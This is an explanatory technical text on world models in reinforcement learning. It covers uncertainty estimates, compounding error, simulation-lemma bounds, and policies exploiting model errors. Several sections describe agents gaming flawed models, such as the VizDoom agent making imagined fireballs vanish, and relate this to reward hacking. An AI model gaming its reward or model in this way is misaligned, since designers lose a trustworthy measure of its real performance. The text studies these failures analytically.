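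PlaNet's random state is a vector of 30 numbers, each with a Gaussian distribution. A single Gaussian over sideways displacement misrepresents a robot that slides either left or right. A Gaussian latent state is less restrictive, because the decoder can turn negative values into an image of a slide to the left and positive values into an image of a slide to the right. DreamerV2 replaced the Gaussians with categorical variables, which each take one of a fixed number of values, called classes. A categorical variable can directly assign a probability of 50% to each slide. DreamerV3 uses 32 variables with 32 classes each. Given the memory, the prior draws these variables independently, so if one stands for position and another for heading, a single draw could combine the position from a slide to the left with the heading from a slide to the right. The loss that makes the posterior more predictable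 encourages codes whose variables can be drawn independently without such mismatches.

DreamerV3's categorical distributions are each a mixture of 99% network output and 1% uniform distribution. Each of the 32 classes therefore has a probability of at least 0.01/32, or about 0.03%, and a single variable can contribute at most about 8.1 nats to the KL term. Hafner and colleagues added the mixture because they had seen occasional spikes in the KL losses. The uniform share is 1% whether or not the input is familiar, so it does not measure the model's uncertainty.

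### Ensembles of latent predictors

The prior does not measure epistemic uncertainty, so researchers add a separate estimate of it. Training several complete world models takes a lot of compute, and each would learn its own latent code, so their latent states would not be comparable number by number. The usual solution is to train one world model and add an ensemble of small networks that all predict in its latent space. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) describes such an ensemble of five networks. Each network takes the current latent state and action and predicts a Gaussian for the next latent state. The training target is the latent state that the posterior produces after receiving the next image. The disagreement is a divergence between the five predicted distributions, so it depends on their widths as well as their means.

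The exploration method Plan2Explore rewards an agent for visiting states where the predictions of such networks differ. In the corridor, the five networks could make different predictions about driving onto the wet patch even if the prior has low uncertainty.

In PETS, each particle follows one of the networks through the rollout. Here, the world model alone generates the rollout, and the ensemble only scores each step. The ensemble's disagreement at step 10 therefore indicates how familiar that step's latent state and action are, not whether the rollout is still where the real robot would be. Berger and colleagues found that the two do not always match. The five networks also share an encoder. If the encoder leaves out the sheen on the floor, all five receive the same input for a wet floor as for a dry one, and they will probably agree.

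### Disagreement between value estimates

Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, obtained a measure of uncertainty without training any extra networks. Many model-based agents also learn a value function v(s), an estimate of the return from state s onwards. Such an agent can estimate the value of a state directly, or it can imagine k steps, add up the predicted rewards, and apply the value function to the state it reaches:

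v_k(s) = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹r_k + γᵏ v(s_k)

If the model and the value function are both correct, every k gives the same expected value. A nonzero standard deviation of these expected values across several k is therefore a sign that the model or the value function, or both, are wrong.

Suppose the robot stands at the edge of the wet patch, 10 steps from delivery. If it were certain to cross cleanly, this state would be worth 10 × 0.99¹⁰, or 9.04. If the value function gives 7.00 here but the model predicts four clean steps to a state worth 9.41, the four-step estimate is 0.99⁴ × 9.41, or 9.04. The gap between the two estimates is a sign of possible error. But if the value function also fails to account for the water, both estimates are 9.04, even though a 30% chance of a spin makes the true value about 6.33.

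Filos and colleagues first tried the measure on a 5 by 5 grid, leaving one corner out of the training data. Disagreement was higher in the missing corner than in the squares the agent had visited. They then trained an agent called Muesli on five video games with randomly generated levels. Disagreement was low on the training levels and higher on new ones, but training on more levels reduced it on the new ones.

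They also used the signal to guide exploration in a simulated walking task. When they set all rewards below 0.3 to zero, Dreamer scored 570 out of 1,000. Planning with the average of the value estimates raised this to 690, and adding a bonus for disagreement raised it to 1,000. With a cut-off of 0.5, which made the task harder, the scores were 80, 210 and 330, so about half of the improvement came from planning with the average and the rest from the bonus. Each score is an average over three runs.

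The measure has a particular weakness in the original Dreamer, whose value function learns only from imagined rollouts. Filos and colleagues note that this training makes the value function consistent with the model. If the model always generates clean crossings, the value function learns values that match, and the disagreement shrinks even if the agent never makes a real crossing. DreamerV3 also trains its value function on recorded experience, with a weight of 0.3, compared with 1 for imagined experience.

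### The Lucid World Model

*Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, preprint, September 2026) proposed a way for a categorical world model to indicate how much evidence supports each prediction. The resulting Lucid World Model adds no parameters and needs no extra computation of the prior, but it requires a change in training.

For each latent variable, the network behind the prior outputs K raw scores called logits, one per class. DreamerV3 turns them into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between the logits. The Lucid World Model passes each logit ℓᵢ through the function ln(1 + exp ℓᵢ), which is never negative, and treats the result as an amount of evidence eᵢ for class i. With S as the total evidence, the doubt and the predicted probabilities are

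u = W/(W + S)

Pᵢ = (1 − u) eᵢ/S + u/K

W is a constant, usually 2, that sets how much evidence it takes to reduce the doubt. Suppose there are three classes with evidence of 6, 2 and 0. Then S = 8, the doubt is 2/10 = 0.2, and the probabilities are 0.67, 0.27 and 0.07. With no evidence, the doubt is 1 and each class has a probability of 1/3.

DreamerV3's formula has the same form, with the doubt fixed at 0.01. With W = 2, solving 0.01 = 2/(2 + S) gives S = 198. On this interpretation, DreamerV3 treats every transition as having 198 units of evidence, whether the transition appears in the training data thousands of times or never. DreamerV3 keeps no such count, and the figure depends on W. With W = 1, which Wen and colleagues use for one of their models, it would be 99.

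The new formula alone does not make S track experience. Many different totals give the same probabilities, and the ordinary training loss depends only on the probabilities. Wen and colleagues therefore add a penalty on evidence:

β Σ KL[Dir(e + W/K) ‖ Dir(W/K)]

Here β is a weight, the sum runs over the latent variables, and Dir is a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of probabilities that narrows as evidence grows. The penalty is zero when there is no evidence. On dry floor, the ordinary loss keeps the evidence high because sharp predictions require it. No recorded transition keeps it high for driving onto the wet patch, so the penalty should lower the evidence there.

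Wen and colleagues prove that this works when each pair of state and action has its own evidence. In a neural network all pairs share parameters, so experiments must test whether the evidence really falls on the wet patch. The proof also shows that, with plenty of data, the doubt settles near K times the probability of the least likely class. If a slip has three outcomes with true probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the doubt stays near 0.6 after a million slips, and S is only about 1.3. The doubt therefore still contains some environmental noise. With 32 classes the effect may often be small, since at least one class will usually be almost impossible.

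The posterior changes too, adding the new image's evidence to the prior's, so an observation can never raise the doubt. In the example with evidence of 6, 2 and 0, an image that adds 4 to the first class lowers the doubt from 0.2 to 0.14. An image that adds 4 to the third class, which had no evidence, is a surprise and changes the predicted probabilities, but it also lowers the doubt to 0.14.

### Trust along a rollout

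To carry doubt through a rollout, Wen and colleagues define the trust in a step as

τ = (1 − ū) / (1 − 0.01)

where ū is the doubt averaged over the latent variables. Trust is 1 when the doubt is at its minimum of 0.01. The trust in a whole rollout is the product of the trusts of its steps, so one doubtful step reduces it for everything that follows. If the doubt is 0.4 on each of the four steps across the wet patch, each step has a trust of 0.61 and the crossing has 0.61⁴, or about 0.13.

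The agent can use trust to choose between plans by multiplying each predicted reward by the trust accumulated up to that point. The straight route then scores about 1.1 instead of 8.18, and the robot takes the detour, which scores 7.86. This works because the robot's only reward is positive. If a spin carried a penalty of −10, low trust would shrink the penalty too, and a low-trust route could look safer than it is.

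The Lucid World Model also uses trust when training the policy. Dreamer's training target mixes imagined rewards with estimates from the value function, and at each step it gives 95% of the weight to continuing the rollout. The Lucid World Model multiplies this share by the trust, so at a trust of 0.61 it falls to about 58% and the value function supplies the rest. Wen and colleagues prove that this reduces the effect of later model errors if the value function is correct. They also prove that the value function still converges to the policy's value in the imagined environment. So if the model keeps generating clean crossings, the value function will still come to reflect them, though trust changes how quickly this happens.

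### How the doubt performed in tests

Wen and colleagues applied the method to four world models: DreamerV3, R2-Dreamer, EMERALD and OC-STORM. They compared the doubt with seventeen other measures, eleven in each of two main tests. In the first, they trained agents in a maze with one room sealed off, then opened the room and checked whether each measure was higher there than in the familiar maze. The score is the probability that a random frame from the new room ranks above a random familiar frame, so 0.5 is chance. These are some of the results, averaged over five runs:

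| World model | Lucid doubt | Entropy of the prediction | Latent ensemble | Spread of three samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| R2-Dreamer | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| EMERALD | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| OC-STORM | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.24 |

Entropy measures how spread out a prediction is. On three of the four models, it was lower in the new room than in the rest of the maze, so those three models made sharper predictions where they had no experience. The formula for doubt did no better when Wen and colleagues applied it to an unmodified DreamerV3, scoring 0.24, so the formula needs the changed training.

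The new room's appearance may explain part of the pattern. Image reconstruction error scored between 0.05 and 0.09, far below chance, on the three models that have a decoder. This means the new room was consistently easier to reconstruct than the familiar maze, perhaps because it looks plainer. A visually complicated room might have produced a different ranking of the measures.

The second test replaced the actions in imagined rollouts with random ones and recorded how much each measure rose. The doubt rose most in all sixteen combinations of model and task. On DreamerV3 it rose by a factor of 1.30 to 2.33, while entropy rose by a factor of at most 1.14. On R2-Dreamer in Crafter, a survival game, the doubt rose by a factor of only 1.15, against 1.14 for the next-highest measure. These ratios do not show how well each measure separates good rollouts from bad ones, since a measure that rises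 by 3% can be a better detector than one that rises by 30% if it fluctuates much less.

In a separate demonstration, the doubt raised an alarm before each of 20 consecutive falls of a simulated running robot, a median of four steps ahead. Entropy raised no alarm before any of them. Wen and colleagues do not report how often the doubt raised an alarm when no fall followed, so its value as a warning remains unclear.

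In the maze experiments, the agent's doubt failed to raise an alarm in the newly opened room on 4 of 29 walks and on 2 of 10 further walks. The agent could also turn around whenever its doubt stayed above the alarm threshold for three frames. Of 145 such turns on two altered maps, 143 happened inside a changed room. The other two were among only 18 turns on the map with a repainted dead end.

The navigation result came from the same map. Wen and colleagues ran the same trained agent twice from the same random seed. When the agent ignored its uncertainty, it circled in the repainted dead end and took 362 steps to reach its goal. When it turned around at the alarm, it took 190. This is only one pair of runs, and turning back was bound to help because the repainted area was a dead end. The repainting didn't move any walls, so the model was still correct about where the agent could go. If the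 goal had been inside the repainted area, the same rule would have turned the agent away from it.

The benefits were smaller in larger trials. In Crafter, the agent imagined eight futures at every step and followed the one with the best score. Over 50 runs of 1,000 steps, weighting the scores by trust reduced deaths from 4.08 to 3.80 per run, about 7%. A Lucid agent also learned the game faster than an ordinary DreamerV3 agent and ended with a game score of 15.6%, compared with 9.0%. The error bars for that comparison reflect variation between episodes, so they give little indication of how much the result would vary if both agents were retrained.

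The size of the doubt is also hard to interpret as an expected error. Over one training run, the error of one-step predictions fell by a factor of almost 25, while the doubt only halved, from 0.194 to 0.093. In another test, Wen and colleagues discarded the fifth of imagined steps with the lowest trust. This removed a substantial part of the error, but so did discarding the steps furthest into the rollout. When they compared only steps at the same depth, discarding by trust removed 11.0% of the error on average, compared with 3.6% when discarding by entropy. Trust therefore adds information beyond depth, though much of its apparent success comes from later predictions being worse.

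### Video models and repeated sampling

Some world models generate the future images themselves, often by diffusion. A diffusion model starts from an image or video of random noise and removes the noise in many small steps, using a network that also takes the earlier frames and the robot's actions as input. A flow-based model also starts from noise, but it follows a learned velocity at each point between noise and data until it reaches a finished video. In both cases, different starting noise leads to a different future.

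Such a model usually does not output a variance or a list of probabilities, so an engineer has to estimate its uncertainty by generating many futures from the same starting point and comparing them. If 30 of 100 videos show the robot spinning on the wet patch, the model's estimated chance of a spin is 30%, with a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. The comparison should use an outcome that matters for the task, such as whether the robot reaches the far side, because differences between pixels could come mostly from flickering reflections on the floor.

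The number of samples matters too. PlaNet, which also samples its futures, scored each candidate plan with a single imagined rollout, and Hafner and colleagues found this sufficient for their tasks. A single rollout would be a poor test for the wet patch, because with a 30% chance of a spin, it would have a 70% chance of showing none.

Samples from a world model can vary even when the model has learned the environment well. If a colleague at the end of the corridor turns left half the time and right half the time, a good model that has seen this thousands of times will produce both futures equally often, and more data should not change that. Conversely, a model that has never seen wheels on a wet floor may generate 100 crossings without a slip. The maze test suggests that sample spread is also a poor measure of ignorance in latent models, since the spread of three samples from one model scored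 below chance on all four.

An engineer needs several models to detect ignorance by sampling, as with ensembles of networks that predict measured states. If one model shows a spin in 30 of 100 videos and another, trained on the same data, shows none, sampling noise cannot plausibly explain the difference, and at least one of the models is wrong. Training two large video models costs about twice as much as training one, and both may still show the robot gliding across the water.

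## How prediction errors grow and mislead the policy

An error of one centimetre in a single prediction would hardly matter to the delivery robot, but it can grow large over an imagined rollout because the model uses each prediction as the input for the next. The agent then picks the plan or policy that scores best in these rollouts, and an error can be the reason for a high score.

### Compounding error

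Suppose the robot plans to follow the dry strip. In its data it always drove close to one line along the wall, and near that line each prediction is off by 1 centimetre towards the middle of the corridor. The second prediction therefore starts 1 centimetre off the line, where the model had slightly less data, so the new error is slightly larger. If each prediction adds 1 centimetre plus a tenth of the error so far, the total is 2.1 centimetres after two steps, 3.3 after three, 15.9 after ten and 88.5 after 24. Constant errors of 1 centimetre would total only 24 centimetres after 24 steps. By then the imagined robot could be on the wet patch, although the same motor commands would keep the real robot on dry floor.

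In *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019), Asadi and colleagues trace compounding error to two sources. The model is imperfect, and from the second step onwards its input is also wrong. The input can even be a state that cannot occur in the environment, which they call "fake". For instance, the imagined robot might overlap with the wall by a few centimetres, and no training example shows what happens next.

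A short inequality describes the growth. Let eₜ be the distance between the imagined and the real state after t steps, and ε the largest error of a single prediction that starts from a correct state. Let L be the model's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which one prediction can magnify a difference between two inputs. Then

eₜ₊₁ ≤ L eₜ + ε

The first term is the old error after magnification, and the second is the new error. Over H steps this gives

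e_H ≤ ε (1 + L + L² + … + Lᴴ⁻¹) = ε (Lᴴ − 1)/(L − 1)

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives essentially the same rate and credits it to a 2018 analysis by Asadi and colleagues. In the corridor example, ε is 1 centimetre and L is 1.1. If L were 0.9, the error would be at most 9.2 centimetres after 24 steps and would never exceed 10 centimetres, no matter how long the rollout was. Long rollouts are therefore most dangerous when L is above 1.

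### When the growth levels off

Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, tested how much error growth depends on the system being modeled. They simulated simple linear systems with a state of three numbers and a parameter, ρ, that controls whether disturbances die out (ρ below 1) or grow (ρ above 1). They trained neural networks to predict each system one step ahead, then ran the networks forward for many steps.

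When ρ was well below 1, the error soon leveled off. As ρ approached 1, predictions quickly got worse, and above 1 the states diverged too fast to plot. Part of the error was unavoidable because the effect of the actions varied randomly between trajectories. When the experimenters set the actions to zero, the errors fell by a factor of about 100, but the curves kept a similar shape.

The delivery robot's movements probably include both kinds of behaviour. If its controller steers it back towards a line along the wall, two slightly different sideways positions converge, so an error in that direction shrinks. On the wet patch, a tiny difference in how a wheel meets the water could decide whether the robot slides left or right.

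Lambert and colleagues concluded that the system's dynamics matter more than the model's design. However, design was decisive in the experiments of *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025). Errors in the predicted states and rewards almost always exploded unless the networks used layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network to a standard size. The only two exceptions came when models whose training data probably had the broadest coverage were tested on random actions. The two papers' results may be compatible, because friction and walls limit where a real robot can end up, but a network's predictions have no such limits outside the range of its training data unless its design provides them.

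Another approach is to change what the model learns to do. Asadi and colleagues trained a model to predict the outcome of a whole sequence of actions at once, so it never takes its own predictions as input. In *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Talvitie studied training the model on its own erroneous outputs so that it learns to return from a wrong state to the recorded path.

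Talvitie also proved that this second method can penalise a perfect model. Suppose a colleague in the corridor turns left or right with equal probability. A perfect model might sample a left turn when the colleague in the recorded data turned right. Training would then push the model to predict that a person on the left will suddenly appear on the right. The same problem affects any method that compares sampled rollouts with real ones step by step. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists several more remedies for compounding error and concludes that none eliminates it.

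### From wrong predictions to wrong values

An error in centimetres does not show how much return the robot could lose. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, uses the model's error to bound the difference between a fixed policy's value in the model and its value in the real environment.

The lemma measures the model's error by the total variation distance between the real and the predicted distribution of the next state:

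δ = ½ Σ |p(s′ | s, a) − p̂(s′ | s, a)|

Here p̂ is the model's probability, and the sum runs over all possible next states. If a step onto wet floor causes a spin 30% of the time and the model predicts none, the distance for that step is 0.3. The lemma uses the largest distance over all states and actions. With rewards between 0 and 1, and ε_R as the largest error in the predicted reward, the standard form is

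|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γδ/(1 − γ)²

where V is the policy's real value and V̂ its value in the model. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, proved a tighter form:

|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

They write both bounds in terms of the sum without the factor of ½, which is 2δ.

Suppose the rewards are exact, δ is 0.01 and γ is 10/11, so the effective horizon and the highest possible value are both 11. The standard bound gives an error of (10/11 × 0.01)/(1/11)², or 1.1. In the tight bound, γ(1 − δ) is 0.9, so the error is at most 11 − 1/(1 − 0.9), or 1.0. A model that misplaces 1% of the probability at each step can therefore produce an error in a policy's estimated value of about 9% of the highest possible value.

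The gap between the bounds widens with the horizon. If h is the effective horizon and the rewards are exact, the standard bound is h(h − 1)δ, and the tight bound is that quantity divided by 1 + (h − 1)δ. At γ = 0.99, with δ still at 0.01, the standard bound is 99 and the tight bound is about 50. The highest possible value is 100, so the standard bound is almost useless there.

Lobel and Parr explain that the old proof loses accuracy because it adds another δ of misplaced probability at every step. With δ = 1%, it allows for 150% after 150 steps, which is impossible. Their proof instead tracks the overlap, which is the probability that the real and imagined distributions share. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − δ of the overlap, so at least (1 − δ)ᵗ remains after t steps. After 150 steps that is 22%, so the misplaced probability is at most 78%.

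They also show that no smaller bound can hold in general. Suppose a robot earns 1 at every step until it gets stuck for good. It has a 1% chance of getting stuck at each step, but the model leaves this out. With γ = 10/11 (about 0.909), this chance has the same effect as lowering the discount factor to 0.9. The robot's value is therefore 11 in the model and 10 in reality, so the error is exactly the 1.0 that the bound allows.

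The agent's loss can be up to twice the bound, because the agent compares policies. If the bound is 1.0, the model may overestimate the chosen policy's value by up to 1.0 and underestimate the best policy's value by as much, so the chosen policy can be up to 2.0 worse than the best one.

These bounds can be far too cautious in practice. In the corridor, the model overrates the straight route by 8.18 − 5.73 = 2.45. If the whole 30% risk of a spin falls on one step, δ is 0.3, and with γ = 0.99 and rewards of up to 10, even the tight bound is about 967. It is so large because it must also hold for tasks in which the robot could earn 10 at every step, whereas this robot earns 10 only once. The engineers also couldn't calculate δ, because it depends on the wet floor, where they have no data.

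### Why optimisation makes errors worse

The simulation lemma covers every policy equally, but an agent chooses the policies with the highest value in the model. This favours policies whose value the model overestimates.

This happens even if the model's errors are unbiased. Suppose 100 plans are each worth 5, and the model's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will then be about 7.5 on average. With 1,000 plans it will be about 8.2, but the chosen plan will still be worth 5.

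A longer search can also make the chosen plan worse if large errors are rare. Suppose one plan in a thousand leads to a poor outcome that the model badly overrates. If the agent evaluates 100 plans, there is about a 10% chance that they include one of these, so it will usually choose a reasonable plan. If it evaluates 10,000, it will almost certainly find one and choose it.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, observed this pattern in published latent world models. They used the cross-entropy method, a common planner that samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 whose predicted final states are closest to a goal image in the model's latent space, samples again near those, and repeats this 30 times. After each repetition, they ran the current plan in a simulator.

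On a task that required moving through a door in a wall, plans made with a model called DINO-WM succeeded on 56% of 148 problems after 11 repetitions, but on only 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost fell throughout. In every case where the researchers could compare a successful earlier plan with a failing final one, the model predicted a lower cost for the failing plan.

Limiting the planner to actions within the range of the training data helped in one task but not in another. In the wall task, the final plan failed on 52% of the problems that some earlier plan had solved, and on 37% with the limit. When a simulated arm had to move a cube, the failure rate was 16% with or without the limit. The failed plans in the cube task used ordinary actions in combinations that the model mispredicted.

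The severity of the problem varied across the thirteen combinations of model, task and planner that Tian and colleagues tested. Seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had already solved, while the other six lost at most 8%. In the wall task, some position labels in the training data disagreed with the images, and the failing plans exploited this. Tian and colleagues also ran each plan to the end without replanning, so the test does not show how much a robot would lose if it corrected its plan along the way.

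In *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2020) report that in their work with physical robots, planners exploited inaccuracies in a video prediction model and in the reward function, which made performance inconsistent. Average prediction error is a poor guide to this risk. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that a planner can prefer the wrong action even when the usual prediction measures look acceptable.

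### The VizDoom experiment

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained an agent entirely inside a learned model of a video game and then tested it in the real game. The game was Take Cover, a VizDoom scenario in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs that the agent has to dodge. The agent's score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100. An average above 750 over 100 games counts as solving the task.

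The training data came from 10,000 recorded games played with random actions. One network learned to compress each image into 64 numbers, and a second learned to predict the next set of numbers and whether the agent would die. The second network predicted a mixture of several Gaussians, so it could represent separate outcomes such as "a monster shoots" and "no monster shoots". The policy was a linear formula with 1,088 parameters, which an evolutionary algorithm adjusted to increase survival time in the model.

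In early experiments, the agent learned to exploit flaws in the model. In some games, it moved so that the imagined monsters never fired. In others, its movements made fireballs disappear as they began to form. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber note that the agent had an advantage in finding such tricks because its policy received the model's internal memory as well as the compressed image.

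To make cheating harder, they varied the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its sampled predictions are. At a low temperature, the model nearly always produces its most likely prediction. A temperature of 1 uses the probabilities as the model learned them, and higher values make unlikely outcomes more common. They trained agents at five temperatures, and the real scores are averages over 100 games:

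| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

The agents trained at the two lowest temperatures achieved nearly perfect scores in the model, but in the real game they scored slightly below a random policy, which scored 210. At a temperature of 0.1, the monsters in the model never fired, whatever the agent did, because the model could not switch to the outcomes in which fireballs form. The agent therefore had no chance to learn to dodge fireballs.

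Raising the temperature to 1.15 lowered the imagined score and increased the real one. The real score was then higher than the imagined one, because the game in the model had become harder than the actual game. At 1.30 the two scores were almost equal, but the agent did worse than at 1.15. The policy with the smallest gap between imagined and real scores is therefore not necessarily the best one. Imagined scores alone cannot show which temperature is best either, because they fall steadily as the temperature rises.

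Raising the temperature makes the whole model more random, including its accurate parts. It also changes only how often the model produces outcomes it already represents. If the delivery robot's model gives a small probability to a spin on wet floor, a higher temperature will produce more imagined spins and make the straight route less attractive. If the model has no such outcome, a higher temperature might make the robot's path more erratic but would not teach the robot about spinning.

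### Training a policy on an ensemble

In *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018) used several models to make model errors harder for the policy to exploit. They first tested a single model on Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, where they repeatedly collected data, trained the model and improved the policy inside it. By the end of each round of policy improvement, the return in the model had risen while the real return was falling.

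They argue that the usual protections against overfitting are not enough here. Validation on held-out data shows whether a model predicts well on data like its training data. But improving the policy changes which states it visits, and tends to move it towards states where data is scarce and the model's errors raise the policy's score.

ME-TRPO trains a set of networks on the same data, each with different random starting weights and a different order of examples. It generates imagined rollouts by choosing one network at random for each step. Trust Region Policy Optimization, a standard algorithm, then improves the policy on these rollouts. After every five updates, ME-TRPO estimates the policy's return in each network and continues as long as the policy has improved in at least 70% of them. If the share stays below 70% for a while, the agent returns to the real environment to collect more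 data.

Results improved as the number of networks rose from one to five, ten and twenty, most clearly on more complex robots such as the half-cheetah and a four-legged "ant". Across six simulated robots, including a humanoid, ME-TRPO matched the performance of leading model-free methods with about a hundredth of the data. But it needed a lot of computing: training on one graphics processor took about 10 hours for Swimmer and 110 hours for the ant, with most of that time spent on the models.

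Kurutach and colleagues tried other ways of combining five networks. Using the average or median of their predictions did not prevent overfitting, and performance on the half-cheetah task fell later in training. Keeping one network for a whole rollout could also lead to overfitting. Choosing a new network at every step was the most reliable method.

That last result is compatible with the case for TS∞, in which each particle follows one network throughout because the corridor's physics stays the same. The two cases differ in how hard the agent optimises. Suppose one of five networks contains a trick like the vanishing fireballs, which raises the predicted reward only if it works for four steps in a row. If each rollout keeps one network, the trick works in a fifth of them, which may be enough for the policy to learn it. If the network changes at random at every step, the trick works in only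 (1/5)⁴ of rollouts, or one in 625. Switching networks thus makes rollouts somewhat less realistic but makes it much harder for a policy to exploit the errors of any one network.

Kurutach and colleagues used an ensemble of networks to estimate the policy's return and decide when to stop improving the policy. They also tried basing this decision on the policy's true return, which a real agent would not know. Unexpectedly, this did worse than using the ensemble because it stopped policy improvement too early, so the agent explored less and collected poorer data for its models.

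The 70% test does not help if all five of the delivery robot's networks treat wet floor as dry, because a policy that crosses the wet patch then improves in all five. Other methods limit how much the agent relies on its model, for instance by keeping rollouts short or subtracting a penalty from the reward where the networks disagree.

### Exploitation as a reversed preference

These experiments raise the question of whether a better model could rule out exploitation altogether. In *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, it could not. They define exploitation by how the model ranks policies. A model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

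J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

where J is the expected return in the real environment and Ĵ is the expected return in the model. In other words, the first policy is better in reality and the second is better in the model.

The delivery robot's model meets this definition. In reality the detour is worth 7.86 and the straight route 5.73, but in the model the straight route is worth 8.18. If the true chance of a spin were 2%, the straight route would be worth 8.02. The model would still overestimate the straight route, but it would rank the two routes correctly.

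The argument that reversals are hard to avoid uses gradients. A policy is a set of probabilities that the agent can adjust, and the gradient of the return gives the small adjustment that would raise the return fastest. If the model's gradient at a policy points in even a slightly different direction from the real environment's, then some adjustment raises the return in the model and lowers it in reality.

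For example, suppose the robot's policy has two adjustable probabilities, one for braking before corners and one for driving at full speed. In reality, each small step up in the braking probability adds one unit of return and the speed probability makes no difference, so the gradient is (1, 0). In the model, a step up in either probability adds one unit, so the gradient is (1, 1). If the braking probability goes down one step and the speed probability goes up two, the robot's real return falls by 1, but its return in the model rises by 1 (−1 + 2). The policies before and after this change are a reversed pair.

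Such an adjustment exists unless the two gradients point in exactly the same direction. Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that if the gradients align in this way throughout even a small region of policies, then the ranking of all policies is the same in the model as in reality. The proof uses the fact that, in a finite environment, the return is a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's probabilities. The values of such a function in a small region determine its values everywhere.

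The resulting theorem shows that the model is always exploitable if three conditions hold. Returns must vary across policies, both in reality and in the model. The model's ranking of the policies must differ from their true ranking. And the set of available policies must contain an open set, meaning it includes some policy together with every policy sufficiently close to it.

Restricting the agent to good policies does not help. The theorem also applies to the set of all policies whose return is within a fixed margin of the best, however small the margin, and to the set of all nearly deterministic policies.

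Small model errors may not mislead a robot that has only a few options, however. If it has two routes and their real values differ by 2.13, a model whose error for each route is less than half that difference will always rank them correctly. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found no general condition under which a model can rank a finite set of policies differently from reality without any reversals. In their counterexample, every possible model ranks the three policies the same way, so no reversal can happen and the example does not show that exploitation is unavoidable for finite sets.

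### The link to reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when an agent scores well on a flawed reward function but does badly by the measure its designers care about. Bhamidipaty and colleagues based their definition of exploitation on a 2022 definition of reward hacking by Skalse and colleagues. The earlier definition has the same form but compares two reward functions in one environment instead of two models of the same environment.

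Every case of exploitation corresponds to a case of reward hacking. Suppose a pair is reversed, so that π is really better but the model ranks π′ higher. The corresponding case of reward hacking keeps the real environment but replaces the reward function with one that scores each state and action by how much more often π′ visits it than π does, with later visits discounted. Under this new reward, π′ beats π, so the new and original rewards rank the two policies in opposite orders. In the corridor, the new reward function would reward the robot for driving on the wet patch and penalize it for using the dry strip. Planning with an accurate model and this reward would produce the same route as planning with the flawed model and the right reward.

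However, some reward errors cause mistakes that no model error could cause. Suppose the designers want the robot to flash a green light, but they reward it for flashing a red one by mistake. The reward depends only on the robot's action, so predictions about where the robot will go don't affect the return. The new theorem implies the earlier result of Skalse and colleagues that reward hacking is unavoidable on large sets of policies, because both are cases of two value functions that rank policies differently.

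### The safe horizon

Many reversals would be harmless. If two routes differ by a hundredth of a point, it hardly matters which one the robot prefers. Bhamidipaty and colleagues therefore define a weaker property. A model is ε-exploitable if there is a reversed pair in which the first policy is better by more than ε in reality and the second is better by more than ε in the model. (This ε is a margin in return, not the one-step prediction error from earlier.)

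The tight simulation lemma then gives a horizon within which no such pair exists. Let B be the largest error that the lemma allows in the value of any one policy. In an ε-exploitable pair, the real gap and the opposite gap in the model together exceed 2ε. This disagreement has to come from errors in the values of the two policies, which can add up to at most 2B. So if B is no larger than ε, the model cannot be ε-exploitable. Setting B equal to ε and solving for the effective horizon gives

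H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]/2

For rewards between 0 and 1, a model with error δ cannot cause a reversal larger than ε if 1/(1 − γ) is at most H. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the square root is 20 and H is 11. This matches the earlier worked example, where an effective horizon of 11 gave a value error of exactly 1.0.

For ε = 1, the formula simplifies to H = 1 + 1/√δ, so a model with δ = 0.0001 has a safe horizon of 101. Making the horizon about ten times longer requires a model with a hundredth of the error. If γ is 0.99, as in the corridor, the model could misplace only about 0.01% of the probability at any step, even in states the agent has never visited.

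In the worst case, a 1% error in a model's transition probabilities makes a policy's value wrong by a full step's reward once the effective horizon reaches 11. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 per step until it gets stuck for good, after which it earns nothing. One action never gets it stuck and another has a 1% chance of doing so each time, but the model has the two actions the wrong way round. At an effective horizon of 11, always taking the safe action is worth exactly 1.0 more than always taking the risky one, but the model predicts that it is worth exactly 1.0 less. With any longer horizon, both differences exceed 1.

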